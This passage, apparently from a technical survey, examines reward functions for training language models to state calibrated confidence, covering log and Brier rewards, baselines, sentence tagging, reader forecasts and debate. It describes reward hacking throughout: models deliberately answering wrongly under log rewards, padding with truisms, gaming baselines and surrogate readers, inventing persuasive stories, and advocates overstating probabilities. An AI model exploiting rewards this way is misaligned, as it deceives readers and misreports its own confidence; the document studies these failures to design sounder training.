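H(p) is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when p is 0 or 1 and peaks at 0.69 when p is one half.

| Chance of being right | Brier alone | Correctness + Brier | Correctness + log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −0.19 | 0.06 | −0.31 |
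| 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.75 | −0.19 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the last column, an answer that is certain to be wrong scores higher (0) than one with an even chance of being right (−0.19). The model gains by trying only if its chance of being right is above about 65%.

Damani and colleagues tested this on a deliberately uncertain task. A model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities and was asked to predict the next draw, but it could instead name an invalid option with 0% confidence. When the reward combined correctness with the Brier score, the model predicted correctly 34.4% of the time. When it combined correctness with the log score, the model named the invalid option almost every time and its accuracy was zero. This did not happen on HotpotQA, where the log version reached 59.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.07, both slightly worse than the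 Brier version. These results left open whether the problem would arise on realistic questions.

It does, as Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a version of HotpotQA with two source paragraphs removed at random, which made some questions much harder.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
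|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Correctness + Brier | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Correctness + twice the Brier reward | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Correctness + log | 20% | 6% | 2% |

Accuracy fell proportionally most on the hard questions, as expected if the model gave up when it was unlikely to answer correctly. The last two rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero on a set of difficult mathematics problems but did little harm on the original HotpotQA. A developer therefore can't assume that a reward that is safe on one set of questions will be safe on another.

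Tan and colleagues also give a general test for any proper pair of rewards, one for right answers and one for wrong answers, that each depend on the stated confidence. The pair creates no incentive to answer wrongly on purpose if, as confidence approaches zero, a right answer still earns at least as much as a wrong one. Correctness plus Brier reward just passes, because both answers earn 0 at zero confidence. Doubling the Brier part makes it fail, because a right answer then earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0. The log reward fails at any weight, but clipping the stated confidence can fix this. With a weight of about 0.19, the log reward passes as long as the stated confidence stays above 1/203, or roughly 0.5%, and training with that version preserved accuracy in the experiments.

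A reward can pass the test and still train a model poorly. A hybrid of the Brier and log rewards passes, but training with it gave 33% accuracy on the easier mathematics problems, compared with 53% when training rewarded correctness alone.

### What training has achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Two thirds of the questions were missing one or both of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. For each question, it wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and then its confidence. This training produced the fall in ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 at nearly equal accuracy.

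The reward accounts for most of the gain. With the reward but no written analysis, ECE was still only 0.09, whereas prompting the model trained for correctness to write an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The gain was smaller with Qwen3-8B, whose ECE fell from 0.36 to 0.23. On new kinds of questions, Qwen2.5-7B's confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%.

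Accuracy was lower when *RL-ARC* repeated the method on mathematics, averaging 54.8% instead of 56.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and 52.1% instead of 59.5% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

Another way to protect accuracy is to train only the stated confidence, not the answer. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) had a Llama model answer trivia questions and then, in a separate step, state its confidence from 0 to 10. It applied a clipped log reward only to the confidence. Changing the answer could not increase the model's reward, so the log reward's weakness did not reduce accuracy, which stayed at 63.1%. ECE fell from 0.35 to 0.02.

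They also tested questions with several answers, each with its own confidence, which is closer to an argument with several claims. ECE on these questions fell from 0.53 to 0.08. A model trained only on single answers reached 0.18, so some of the skill carried over.

For arguments, this design would mean finishing the text first and then training the generator only on the numbers attached to its claims. That is probably the safest place to start. It would make the generator's stated confidence more honest, but it would not improve its choice of claims.

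*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains on a proper scoring rule directly, without reinforcement learning. Just before a model writes a percentage, it assigns a probability to each number from 0 to 100. ConfTuner calculates the squared error for each number, averages these errors weighted by the model's probabilities, and trains the model to lower that average. If the answer has a 67% chance of being right, the average is lowest when the model puts all its weight on "67", because any weight on another number adds the squared distance from 67%. Every possible number contributes to each update, not just the one the model wrote. On HotpotQA, ECE fell from 0.48 to 0.04 with a Llama model, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 with a Qwen model.

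Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, reach the correctness plus Brier reward differently, by modeling readers. Each reader relies on an answer only if its stated confidence is at least a threshold, t. If the reader relies on it, the model earns 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. If not, the model earns 2t − 1, so holding back earns more with stricter readers.

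Suppose the model states 80% and readers' thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Four fifths of readers rely on the answer, and they contribute 0.8 if it is right and −0.8 if it is wrong. The remaining fifth contribute 0.16 in either case. The total is 0.96 if the answer is right and −0.64 if it is wrong, which equals correctness plus the Brier reward (1 − 0.2² and 0 − 0.8²). The two are equal at every confidence. If more of the readers are very tolerant or very strict, the average is close to a clipped log reward instead.

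This is the most useful way to think about choosing a rule for arguments, because it makes the choice depend on the audience. A shopkeeper about to sign a ten-year lease needs far more certainty than someone merely curious about Mill Street, and a developer who knew the mix of readers could weight the thresholds to match.

Wu and colleagues first tried stating the threshold in the prompt, but the model's refusals barely changed with it. Averaging over thresholds worked better. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics and tested it on 100 very hard problems. Its smoothed ECE was 0.18, compared with 0.56 after training on correctness alone, and its accuracy was 39.5%, compared with 36.1%.

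| Work | Model | Compared with | ECE, familiar kind of question | ECE, new kinds of question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Training on correctness alone | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.46 → 0.21 |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Before training | 0.35 → 0.02 | Medicine 0.45 → 0.11; common sense 0.28 → 0.29 |
| Li and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Before training | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.23 → 0.13 (average of four sets) |
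| Wu and colleagues (smoothed ECE) | Qwen3-4B | Before training | 0.63 → 0.18 | Obscure facts 0.82 → 0.46 |

The models, questions and points of comparison differ, so the table can't show which method is best. It does show that calibration is much easier on the kind of question used in training. An argument generator will constantly write about new subjects, so the right-hand column is the better guide to what to expect.

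Some newer work deals with several statements in one text. Wu and colleagues asked their model for a confidence in each step of a solution. Only the final answer had a known outcome, so they combined the confidences into one number, either by multiplying them or by taking the lowest, and scored that. Multiplying can hide overconfidence. Ten steps at 80% each give 11% for the whole, which may be about right for a wrong solution even though 80% is too high for its faulty steps. Taking the lowest worked better. It reduced the smoothed error for individual steps from 0.46 to 0.26, while multiplying reduced it to 0.31. But only the lowest confidence then affects the reward, so training does not directly reward accuracy in the others. Where claims have outcomes of their own, scoring them one by one is better.

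*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) does this for sets of three answers. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average squared error of the three confidences. On medical diagnosis, ECE over all the answers was 0.04, compared with 0.10 when only correctness was rewarded. On hard HotpotQA questions, the model's three confidences tended to add up to 100%, although the right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time. The ECE of its first answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for a model trained to give one answer.

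*RL-ARC* adds a second confidence, in the reasoning that led to the answer. The reward penalizes any gap between the two confidences when the answer is right, and high confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. On new kinds of questions, ECE was 0.16, compared with 0.20 for correctness plus Brier reward. However, the combined reward is no longer proper. If both penalties have a weight of 1 and the model can choose both confidences freely, it maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence in the answer of p / (1 + p(1 − p)), where p is the chance that the answer is right. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, that is 58%. Part of the improvement may therefore come from a downward pull that offsets overconfidence, so it is worth checking the algebra of any extra term before adding it to a proper rule.

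### Padding and truisms

In all of these experiments, a question determines what counts as an answer, but nothing similar limits the claims in an argument. The correctness plus Brier reward has an obvious flaw when the generator can write any number of claims on any subject.

Adding up p² across claims rewards padding. Suppose an argument makes five relevant claims, each with a 70% chance of being true. Each earns p² = 0.49 on average, so together they earn 2.45. The generator then adds ten claims that the pedestrian counter will record an even number of visitors on a certain day, each with a 50% chance of being true. These earn another 2.5 on average, which roughly doubles the reward.

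Averaging prevents this but rewards truisms. The five relevant claims average 0.49, whereas an argument that claims only that Mill Street will still exist in a year, with 99.9% confidence, averages 0.998. The generator can also raise its score by weakening a good claim. If visits have a 70% chance of rising by at least 10% and a 90% chance of rising by at least 1%, the weaker claim scores 0.81 and the stronger one 0.49. Dropping the correctness reward doesn't help, because the Brier reward alone is never positive, so the generator would do best by making no claims.

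Training for factual accuracy has already produced all of these habits. Amatya and colleagues found irrelevant claims in about two fifths of the answers from every method that wrote long ones. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), rewarding only the share of supported facts raised that share by 24.7 percentage points, but a judge preferred the new answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time. Adding a reward for relevance raised that rate to 54.4% and kept nearly all of the gain in accuracy. When the researchers put a heavy weight on detail, the model produced 88% more facts and the preference rate fell to 45.7%.

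*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the opposite behavior, in which the model avoided errors by writing short, uninformative answers. When the researchers rewarded it for making as many claims as it had before training, it wrote more but was somewhat less accurate.

*Think Through Uncertainty* subtracts a fixed deduction from the score for each claim. A true claim scores 1 minus the deduction and a false one loses the deduction, so a claim is worth making only if its probability is higher than the deduction. With a deduction of 0.6, the even-number claims would no longer be worth making. A truism would still score 0.4, the highest expected score of any claim.

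*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) deals with truisms more directly. Its method checks each sentence against the question, without the sources, and removes those that are trivially true. Scoring arguments requires something close to this, since the value of a claim depends on what a reader would have believed without it. But a yes-or-no filter can't distinguish a slightly informative claim from a very informative one.

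### Scoring against a baseline

A baseline, b, makes that distinction. This outside probability for the same claim can come from a crowd of forecasters or from another model that has not seen the argument. The generator earns the amount by which its squared error is smaller than the baseline's:

Reward = (b − a)² − (q − a)²

The first term does not contain q, so the generator cannot change it by stating a different confidence, and the rule stays strictly proper. The expected values of the two squared errors are (p − b)² + p(1 − p) and (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The shared part cancels:

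Expected reward = (p − b)² − (q − p)²

An honest generator scores (p − b)² on average. The score rewards information that the baseline lacks, so a claim on which both agree scores zero, however likely the claim is.

| Claim | p | b | Correctness + Brier: p² | Against the baseline: (p − b)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mill Street will still exist in a year | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0 |
| The counter will show an even number | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
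| Visits will rise by at least 10% | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| Half the empty shops will fill again | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The last row shows another advantage of scoring against the baseline. Correctness plus Brier reward gives very little for a warning that the shops probably won't fill, unless the generator rewrites it as a negative claim at 80%. Against the baseline, each wording scores 0.09. The correctness reward is also no longer needed, and the developer should leave it out because it would make the generator gain from truisms again. A deliberately false claim at 0% scores nothing if the baseline also puts it at 0%.

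An overconfident generator can have a negative expected reward. If the true probability is 0.7, the baseline is 0.6 and the generator states 0.9, its expected reward is 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.03. Repeating the baseline would have given it zero. The generator therefore gains on average from departing from the baseline only if its own figure is closer to the true probability.

The log reward has a similar version, the logarithm of the generator's probability for the actual outcome minus the logarithm of the baseline's. The choice between them affects which claims the generator will look for. Suppose the baseline gives a flood in the car park a 0.1% chance and the generator has good evidence for 2%. The expected reward for this claim is 0.0004 under the Brier version, about a hundredth of the reward for the claim about visits. Under the log version it is 0.041, half of the reward for the claim about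 visits. The Brier version therefore gives the generator almost no incentive to mention unlikely disasters, which matters if the argument is supposed to warn people about them.

The developer must use a baseline for exactly the claim being scored, with the same source, date and threshold. A crowd's forecast of whether visits will "rise" is not a baseline for a rise of at least 10%. The baseline should also rest on information as recent as the generator's. Otherwise, the generator is rewarded for repeating news that is already public. If the council announced free parking last week and the crowd made its forecasts in January, anyone who has read the announcement can beat the baseline.

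Above all, the baseline must not depend on the stated confidence. Suppose a crowd starts at 50%, reads the argument and moves halfway towards the generator's figure. If the claim's true probability is 70%, the generator would do best by stating about 63%, because this leaves the crowd further from the truth than stating 70% would. The text could also mislead readers who don't see the number, and their mistake would raise the generator's score. The developer should therefore show the source of the baseline only the claim and its definition, and record its answer before anyone sees the argument.

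The generator can still game the score despite these precautions. It can favour subjects on which the baseline is poorly informed, whether or not they matter to the reader. For example, it might have the council's paint order, which shows that the new benches will be green, while the crowd gives green one chance in five. Stated with near certainty, that claim scores about 0.64, sixteen times as much as the claim about visits, but it is useless to the shopkeeper. The generator might also word a claim so that the baseline misreads it. A baseline measures how surprising a claim is, so the developer still needs another way to judge its relevance.

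Systematic errors in the baseline also make some rewards easy to earn. If the baseline comes from a crowd that never goes above 95%, a truism stated at 99.9% earns 0.0024. A hundred truisms earn 0.24, six times as much as the claim about visits. Subtracting a small fixed amount from the reward for each claim prevents this. It doesn't affect the incentive to be honest, because the amount doesn't depend on the stated confidence. If the amount is 0.01, a claim has a positive expected reward only when the generator's honest probability differs from the baseline by more than ten percentage points.

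Even with such a penalty, the generator can earn several rewards for the same insight. If it finds that the crowd underestimates visits, it could claim rises of at least 9%, 10% and 11%, and collect nearly the full reward for each. The developer could average the rewards for claims that depend on the same record, or allow a fixed number of claims per argument, as Puri and colleagues do with answers.

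Scores against a baseline are also noisy. If the baseline is 50% and the generator honestly states 70%, it gains 0.16 if visits rise by at least 10% and loses 0.24 if they don't. The average gain is 0.04, but the standard deviation is 0.18, more than four times as large. Over 100 such independent claims, the expected total is 4 with a standard deviation of 1.8, so a well-informed generator would still occasionally finish close to zero. A developer who rewards only surprising claims will therefore need a large number of them with known outcomes.

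## Long texts: scoring each sentence or scoring the reader's forecast

A paragraph usually makes several claims, which its reader combines into one impression. A developer can apply a scoring rule to the claims or to the impression. In the first method, the generator states its confidence in every sentence and receives a reward for each number. In the second, a reader studies the text and forecasts the answer to a question, and the generator's reward depends on how good the forecast is. Researchers have trained models both ways, but on factual text rather than arguments.

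### A number on every sentence

In *LOVEC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained two models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, to end every sentence with a whole number from 0 to 10, where 10 means the sentence is very likely correct. The models wrote answers of about 130 words on what they knew about a person, place or thing. A checker with access to Wikipedia pages or search results rated each sentence on the same scale, giving 10 if every detail was accurate and 4 to 6 if the sentence mixed true and false information. For the tests, the checker was GPT-4o. On a sample of 312 sentences, its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the average of two human annotators' ratings. The annotators' ratings had a correlation of 0.91 with each other.

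The reward is a log reward, averaged over the sentences. If c is the tag divided by 10 and f is the rating divided by 10, each sentence earns

f ln c + (1 − f) ln(1 − c)

which is highest when c equals f. A sentence rated 6 earns −0.67 with a tag of 6 and −0.98 with a tag of 9.

Because the ratings are graded, the tag is an expected rating rather than a probability. A sentence that is certain to be rated 6 should be tagged 6, but so should a sentence with a 60% chance of being entirely right and a 40% chance of being entirely wrong. Someone deciding whether to rely on the sentence would want to know which case applies. An argument generator can avoid this ambiguity by making one claim per sentence, with each claim scored as 1 or 0.

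Zhang and colleagues compared three kinds of training. Every model began with supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate answers whose tags equal the checker's ratings. One version then had a second round of supervised fine-tuning. Another used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to make the better of two texts more likely. Both texts had the same sentences, but the better one was tagged with the checker's ratings and the other with random wrong numbers. The third version, the only one to use the log reward, was trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and those that score above the group's average are reinforced.

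The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on three test sets. The training examples came from the same collection as the first test set. The ECE is a variant for graded ratings, and the rank correlation measures whether more accurate sentences received higher tags. For comparison, the first row shows LUQ, an older method that generates several answers and measures how much they agree.

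| Method | ECE: mixed subjects | ECE: biographies | ECE: popular subjects | Rank correlation (same order) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUQ | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.57, 0.64, 0.63 |
| Fine-tuning only | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.59, 0.59, 0.53 |
| DPO | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.62, 0.67, 0.63 |
| GRPO | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.63, 0.69, 0.63 |

Imitating well-tagged answers was not enough. DPO and GRPO both brought the tags much closer to the ratings, and they were about 20 times as fast as LUQ because they didn't sample extra answers. The rank correlations improved less, but they are still worth reporting because tags can be right on average and give almost no indication of which sentences to trust. This was true of the untrained model on the mixed subjects, where its ECE was only 0.06 but its rank correlation was 0.09.

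The log reward also did better than two alternatives on the mixed subjects, where GRPO reached an ECE of 0.08 with the log reward, 0.09 with the squared error and 0.10 with the plain distance. The plain distance should teach overstatement, but it did surprisingly little harm. This may be because the ratings were graded, so the best tag under the plain distance is the median rating, which need not be 0 or 10.

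The published code for the reward departs from the formula by raising the scaled reward to the power of 1.5, to make training more sensitive, and by adding a small bonus for accuracy. The exponent makes the rule slightly improper. If a sentence had a 70% chance of being entirely right and were otherwise entirely wrong, the best tag would be about 7.2, which still rounds to 7.

The bonus is too small to remove the log reward's incentive to write falsehoods on purpose. Under this code, a sentence that is certain to be false earns 31.6 with a tag of 0, while one honestly tagged 7 earns 28.6 on average. The models did not exploit this. Their answers stayed about as long as before, and average accuracy rose from 0.72 to 0.73 with GRPO and 0.74 with DPO. But the training was short, it included other rewards, such as one for informativeness, and a penalty kept the GRPO model close to where it started.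 Longer training might not give the same result.

One of the paper's examples is a legal answer about *Daubert*, a 1993 US Supreme Court decision on scientific evidence. The model wrote that the decision gave the job of evaluating expert evidence to a panel of court-appointed scientific advisers, and gave this claim a confidence of 8. Three sentences later, it wrote that the decision emphasised the trial judge's role as gatekeeper, and gave that a 10. The claim about the panel is false, and it also fits badly with the later sentence. A reward that scores one sentence at a time cannot penalise the contradiction, only the overconfidence in whichever sentence is wrong. This gap matters more in an argument, whose sentences are supposed to support each other, than in an encyclopedia entry.

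### One reward for many numbers

Reinforcement learning usually gives a whole text one reward, so when a text contains ten confidence numbers, the effect of each one is hard to detect. Suppose two texts make ten claims each, and every claim receives the correctness plus Brier reward. In the first text, eight claims are true and all ten are stated with 100% confidence, so the total is 8 − 2 = 6. In the second, five claims are true and all ten are stated with a calibrated 50%, so the total is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. Training reinforces the first text, including its overconfidence. Stating 80% confidence throughout, matching its accuracy, would have raised its total only to 6.4.

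*Think Through Uncertainty* reports this problem in practice. Its model first lists its planned claims with a confidence for each, then writes the answer. When the researchers combined correctness and the Brier score in one GRPO reward, about 95% of the stated confidences ended up above 0.9. Sampling 16 texts per prompt instead of 4 helped only slightly.

The researchers then trained confidence and correctness separately. They first used DPO to train the confidence on pairs of texts that made the same claims with different confidence numbers. Next they rewarded correctness, but applied that reward only to the words of the claims, not the numbers. They compared the versions mainly by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. The combined reward reached 0.62 and the separate training reached 0.67, which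 is still weak. There was no clear winner on ECE, because GRPO on confidence alone and the full separate method both reached 0.136.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Zhang and colleagues, whose GRPO model did well. The difference may be partly due to their reward, which depended almost entirely on the tags, so differences in accuracy between texts mattered less. However, *Think Through Uncertainty* also tried GRPO on confidence alone, and the AUROC did not improve. Neither paper tests the other's method.

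DPO has a drawback for argument generators that doesn't show up in fact-checking. Both papers build the better text of each pair by moving the numbers towards the checker's verdict. If the claims are predictions, the verdict is either true or false, so the numbers in the better text will be 100% or 0%. Even if each claim has a 70% chance of coming true, the figure of 70% would never appear in the better text, and the generator would learn to avoid it. Ranking two plausible figures by their Brier reward doesn't solve this either. A claim at 90% beats the same claim at 70% whenever it comes true, seven times out of ten, and DPO doesn't account for the three losses outweighing the seven wins.

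A numerical reward keeps the size of the losses, so for predictions it seems better to stay with reinforcement learning and give each number its own reward, applied only to that number. *Think Through Uncertainty* uses the same technique in reverse on the words of its claims.

### Calibrating the reader

Band and colleagues instead asked what a reader should believe after reading the text. They took the term "linguistic calibration" from earlier work on replies that make a single claim, and defined it for text of any length.

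Let z be the text, x a question the reader meets later, and y its answer. The reader uses the text and the question to make a forecast, f(x, z), which assigns a probability to each possible answer. The generator is linguistically calibrated for this reader if the reader's forecasts are calibrated. For instance, 40% of the answers to which the reader assigns a probability of 40% should be right.

The definition doesn't require the text to contain numbers. The generator may write "75%", "probably" or "either A or B", as long as the reader draws the right conclusion. Under this definition, calibration also depends on the reader. A text that uses the word "likely" could be calibrated for someone who takes it to mean 75% but not for someone who takes it to mean 90%.

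The strictest version of the definition requires the whole forecast to be calibrated, while the weakest requires this only of the probability of the reader's top answer, which is what the ECE measures. Even the weakest version is useful to a reader who acts on the top answer when its probability is above some threshold and otherwise holds back and takes a fixed loss. If the forecasts are calibrated in this sense, the reader can use them to find the threshold that is best on average and to work out the average loss in advance.

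These guarantees assume that the text does not affect the answer. This assumption is safe for trivia, but an argument that persuades the council to keep Mill Street open would affect the visitor count.

### Teaching a model to write for a reader

The training has two stages. In the first, Band and colleagues taught the model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, to express doubt, using a method they call summary distillation. They turned trivia questions into requests for a paragraph, for example about the classic novel whose young hero hides in an apple barrel on a ship. Llama answered each request eight times. Claude 2, a model from Anthropic, then merged the eight paragraphs into one and gave each claim a confidence based on how often it appeared. If six of the eight paragraphs named *Treasure Island*, the merged paragraph might give that title a likelihood of 75%. The researchers then fine-tuned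 Llama on 10,000 merged paragraphs so that it would write this way in a single attempt.

How often a model repeats a claim shows its consistency, but a model can make the same mistake eight times, so the second stage uses the correct answers. The generator writes a paragraph, a reader forecasts the answer to the original trivia question, and the generator's reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the correct answer.

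Reinforcement learning needs more of these forecasts than people could make, and getting them all from Claude would be expensive. Band and colleagues therefore trained a surrogate reader, made up of two smaller models, to imitate Claude's forecasts. The first model lists every answer to the question that appears in the paragraph, and the second gives each listed answer a probability. All other answers get a probability of zero.

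Since the surrogate reader judges each answer separately, its probabilities may not add up to 1. Without a correction, the generator could profit by writing paragraphs that make the reader nearly certain of several answers at once. The reward therefore includes a normalisation penalty:

Reward = ln f(y) − 5 × |1 − S| + 5

Here f(y) is the probability of the correct answer and S is the sum of all the probabilities. The researchers found that adding the constant 5 at the end made the generator less likely to exploit flaws in the reward. Suppose the reader starts with probabilities that sum to 1 and multiplies each by S. If S is above 1, this adds ln S to the first term, but ln S is smaller than S − 1, so any penalty weight above 1 more than cancels the gain. If S is below 1, both terms get worse. Band and colleagues prove that the rule is strictly proper for any penalty weight above 1.

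One of their test paragraphs is about Hiram Percy Maxim, who invented a muffler for cars and a device for guns. The correct answer for the gun device is the silencer. The trained model's paragraph gave a 50% chance to the Maxim gun, 25% to the silencer and 25% to the machine gun. A comparison model, trained only to be accurate, wrote confidently that it was the Maxim machine gun. The table shows the reward for these two paragraphs, assuming the reader takes them literally, and for two invented ones. The researchers treat any probability below 0.0001 as 0.0001, so the worst possible logarithm is −9.21.

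| What the reader believes after reading | Logarithm | Penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxim gun 50%, silencer 25%, machine gun 25% | −1.39 | 0 | 3.61 |
| Maxim machine gun 100% | −9.21 | 0 | −4.21 |
| Silencer 100% | 0 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Each of the three answers 90% | −0.11 | −8.50 | −3.61 |

The first paragraph favours the wrong answer but still scores far higher than the second, because the reader still gives the right answer some probability after reading it.

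Training also subtracts a penalty when the generator drifts from the model produced by the first stage. If the generator now assigns a paragraph 1,000 times the probability that the first-stage model did, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 1000, or 0.69. Without this penalty, the generator would learn strange wordings that raise its score only because the surrogate reader misreads them.

### How well it worked

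Band and colleagues tested the model on new TriviaQA questions, on questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, on science exam questions (SciQ) and on biomedical questions written by experts (BioASQ). They also had it write biographies of 500 people and checked every claim in them separately. In the other tests, Claude acted as the reader, and in one of them people did too. Each cell of the table gives the accuracy, followed by the ECE.

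| Test | Trained for accuracy only | After summary distillation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, simulated reader | 63.3%, 0.37 | 61.0%, 0.17 | 64.7%, 0.11 |
| TriviaQA, human readers | 59.6%, 0.40 | 57.4%, 0.16 | 60.1%, 0.12 |
| *Jeopardy!* | 64.1%, 0.36 | 62.5%, 0.16 | 65.7%, 0.09 |
| SciQ | 56.1%, 0.44 | 54.9%, 0.31 | 56.9%, 0.21 |
| BioASQ | 38.0%, 0.62 | 38.5%, 0.39 | 38.9%, 0.34 |
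| Biographies, claim by claim | 39.9%, 0.60 | 44.5%, 0.30 | 46.8%, 0.27 |

Comparing against the first column makes the method look better than it is. The accuracy-trained model expresses no doubt, so the evaluation sets its confidence at 100%, and its ECE equals its error rate. Almost any expression of uncertainty would give a lower ECE. Comparing the last two columns is a fairer test of the scoring rule, and it shows smaller gains in every row. With human readers, the ECE fell from 0.16 to 0.12, though the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly.

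Calibration and knowledge were fairly independent. When asked to include probabilities, GPT-4 answered 77.7% of the TriviaQA questions correctly but had an ECE of 0.21, about twice that of the much weaker Llama model. GPT-4 was about as well calibrated as Llama (0.12) when its prompt included eight examples of merged paragraphs.

The biographies are the closest of these tests to an argument, because they contain many claims and the model had never trained on them. During training, each paragraph was tested with only one question, so most of its sentences had no direct effect on the reward. Some of the model's calibration still carried over to individual claims. But an ECE of 0.27 is poor, and the researchers attribute part of the gain in accuracy to less precise claims. The model's paragraphs also tend to end with a confident platitude. After writing that it did not know the details of the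 racing car designer Rory Byrne's career, the model wrote that it was "certain" Byrne had had a profound impact on Formula 1. The biography test leaves out subjective claims, so these sentences don't affect the score.

The test with people covered 1,008 questions, with three paragraphs each. Band and colleagues chose 15 of 117 crowdworkers through two rounds of qualification, and later removed five whose judgements had stopped agreeing with Claude's. This is sensible quality control, but it left workers who resembled the simulated reader more than ordinary readers would. Even so, the correlation between their confidence and Claude's was only 0.63 for the final model, compared with 0.89 between one person and another. The simulated reader is therefore a usable but rough substitute for people.

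### From trivia to persuasion

Band and colleagues told all their readers, human and simulated, to ignore what they already knew about the answer. This makes sense for trivia because it isolates what the text contributes. But readers of an argument usually already have a view, and that view changes what the generator learns.

Suppose that visits to Mill Street have a 70% chance of rising by at least 10%. A sceptical shopkeeper puts the chance at 50% and moves halfway towards any figure in the text. If the reward depends on the shopkeeper's forecast, the generator does best by writing 90%, because this brings the shopkeeper to 70%. A trusting councillor who reads the same text would believe 90%. If the developer trains on both readers equally and uses the Brier reward, the best figure to write is 74%, which brings neither reader to 70%.

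A rule that is proper for the reader's forecast is also proper for the confidence stated in the text only if the reader takes the text's numbers literally. A developer who wants a model to state its confidence honestly should train it with a literal reader, and use readers with their own opinions only to test how the text affects them.

It is hard to make a reader ignore what it already knows. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained a model to answer trivia questions for a simulated listener, which accepts or rejects each answer according to how confident it sounds. The listener had difficulty ignoring its own knowledge even when told to, so they deleted the answer from the text before the listener saw it, leaving only the wording to judge by. This works for an answer of one to three words, but it would not work for an argument, because deleting the claims would leave very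 little to read.

*LACIE* is also the best evidence on tone. The researchers built about 14,000 pairs of responses and used DPO to favour right answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected. They ranked accepted wrong answers lowest. People who later judged the trained model's answers accepted 47% fewer wrong ones and about as many right ones as before. The model had learned to hedge or decline when unsure, and to use an authoritative tone and more detail when it was right.

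In that experiment, tone became informative. Scoring the reader's forecast should have a similar effect on arguments, because the generator is penalized heavily whenever its confident tone misleads the reader. But the reward depends only on the reader's final forecast. If the generator has good grounds to expect more visits, it can earn the full reward by inventing a moving story about a café owner in another town that brings the reader to the right probability. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that untrained models already add invented backstories, such as a memory of seeing a film in the cinema, which make an answer sound more expert. Their reward depends on the final answer and whether the listener accepts it, but not on whether such details are true. Scoring individual sentences does check these details if a record exists, which is the strongest reason to use both methods together.

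Readers also differ in how much risk they will take. *Reliable Decision Making via Calibration Oriented Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) models this difference in a system that looks up documents to guide a user's decision. A simulated user sees the guidance and a confidence score, then decides whether to accept the guidance. An adjustable setting controls how cautious the user is. The researchers train a separate model to predict how often the user will decide correctly, because a system that rates its own guidance tends to be overconfident. An argument generator could be trained with a range of simulated readers, so that it doesn't learn to exploit the habits of one.

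The remaining difference is the questions. Trivia questions have short, known answers, and Band and colleagues wrote each request from the question the reader would face, so the request specified what the text had to cover. For the Mill Street argument, the developer could instead write yes-or-no questions, each with a source, a date and a threshold, and hide them from the generator. For example, the reader might forecast whether visits will rise by at least 10%. Each question needs only one probability, so the surrogate reader doesn't have to extract answers and the normalisation penalty is unnecessary. The same arrangement would work for a debate judge who states a belief instead of picking a winner.

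Under sentence scoring, a generator that tags its own sentences can fill the text with truisms. Hidden questions would also solve this problem, because truisms don't help a reader forecast the number of visitors. The developer can ask the reader for a forecast before and after reading, and reward only the improvement. The developer does have to choose questions that matter to the councillor, since the generator will learn to write about whatever the questions tend to cover.

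## Arguers assigned a side, and verdicts computed from weighed arguments

Before it votes on closing Mill Street, the town council may want to hear both sides. It asks one model for the case in favour of the closure and another for the case against. The first text gives visits a 90% chance of rising by at least 10%, and the second gives them 40%. Each model was told which conclusion to argue for, so its figure is part of its attempt to persuade and doesn't show what probability it would have given without an assigned side. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) compare debating models to lawyers in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. In an adversarial court, each party has a "zealous advocate" who tries to win by any strategy the rules allow.

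A proper scoring rule does not fix this if the stated probability also affects who wins the debate. Suppose a judge takes the stated probability literally, and the advocate for the closure receives the Brier reward plus λ times the probability the judge gives to a rise. If the advocate believes the probability of a rise is p and states q, the expected reward is −(q − p)² + λq, up to a constant, which is highest at q = p + λ/2. With p = 0.7 and λ = 0.2, the advocate does best by stating 80%. An opponent with the same information, who gains when the judge's probability falls, does best by stating 60%.

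A developer can ask each advocate for a separate, private confidence figure, score the judge's confidence instead of the advocates', or compute the verdict from both sides' arguments with a fixed formula.

### A private confidence

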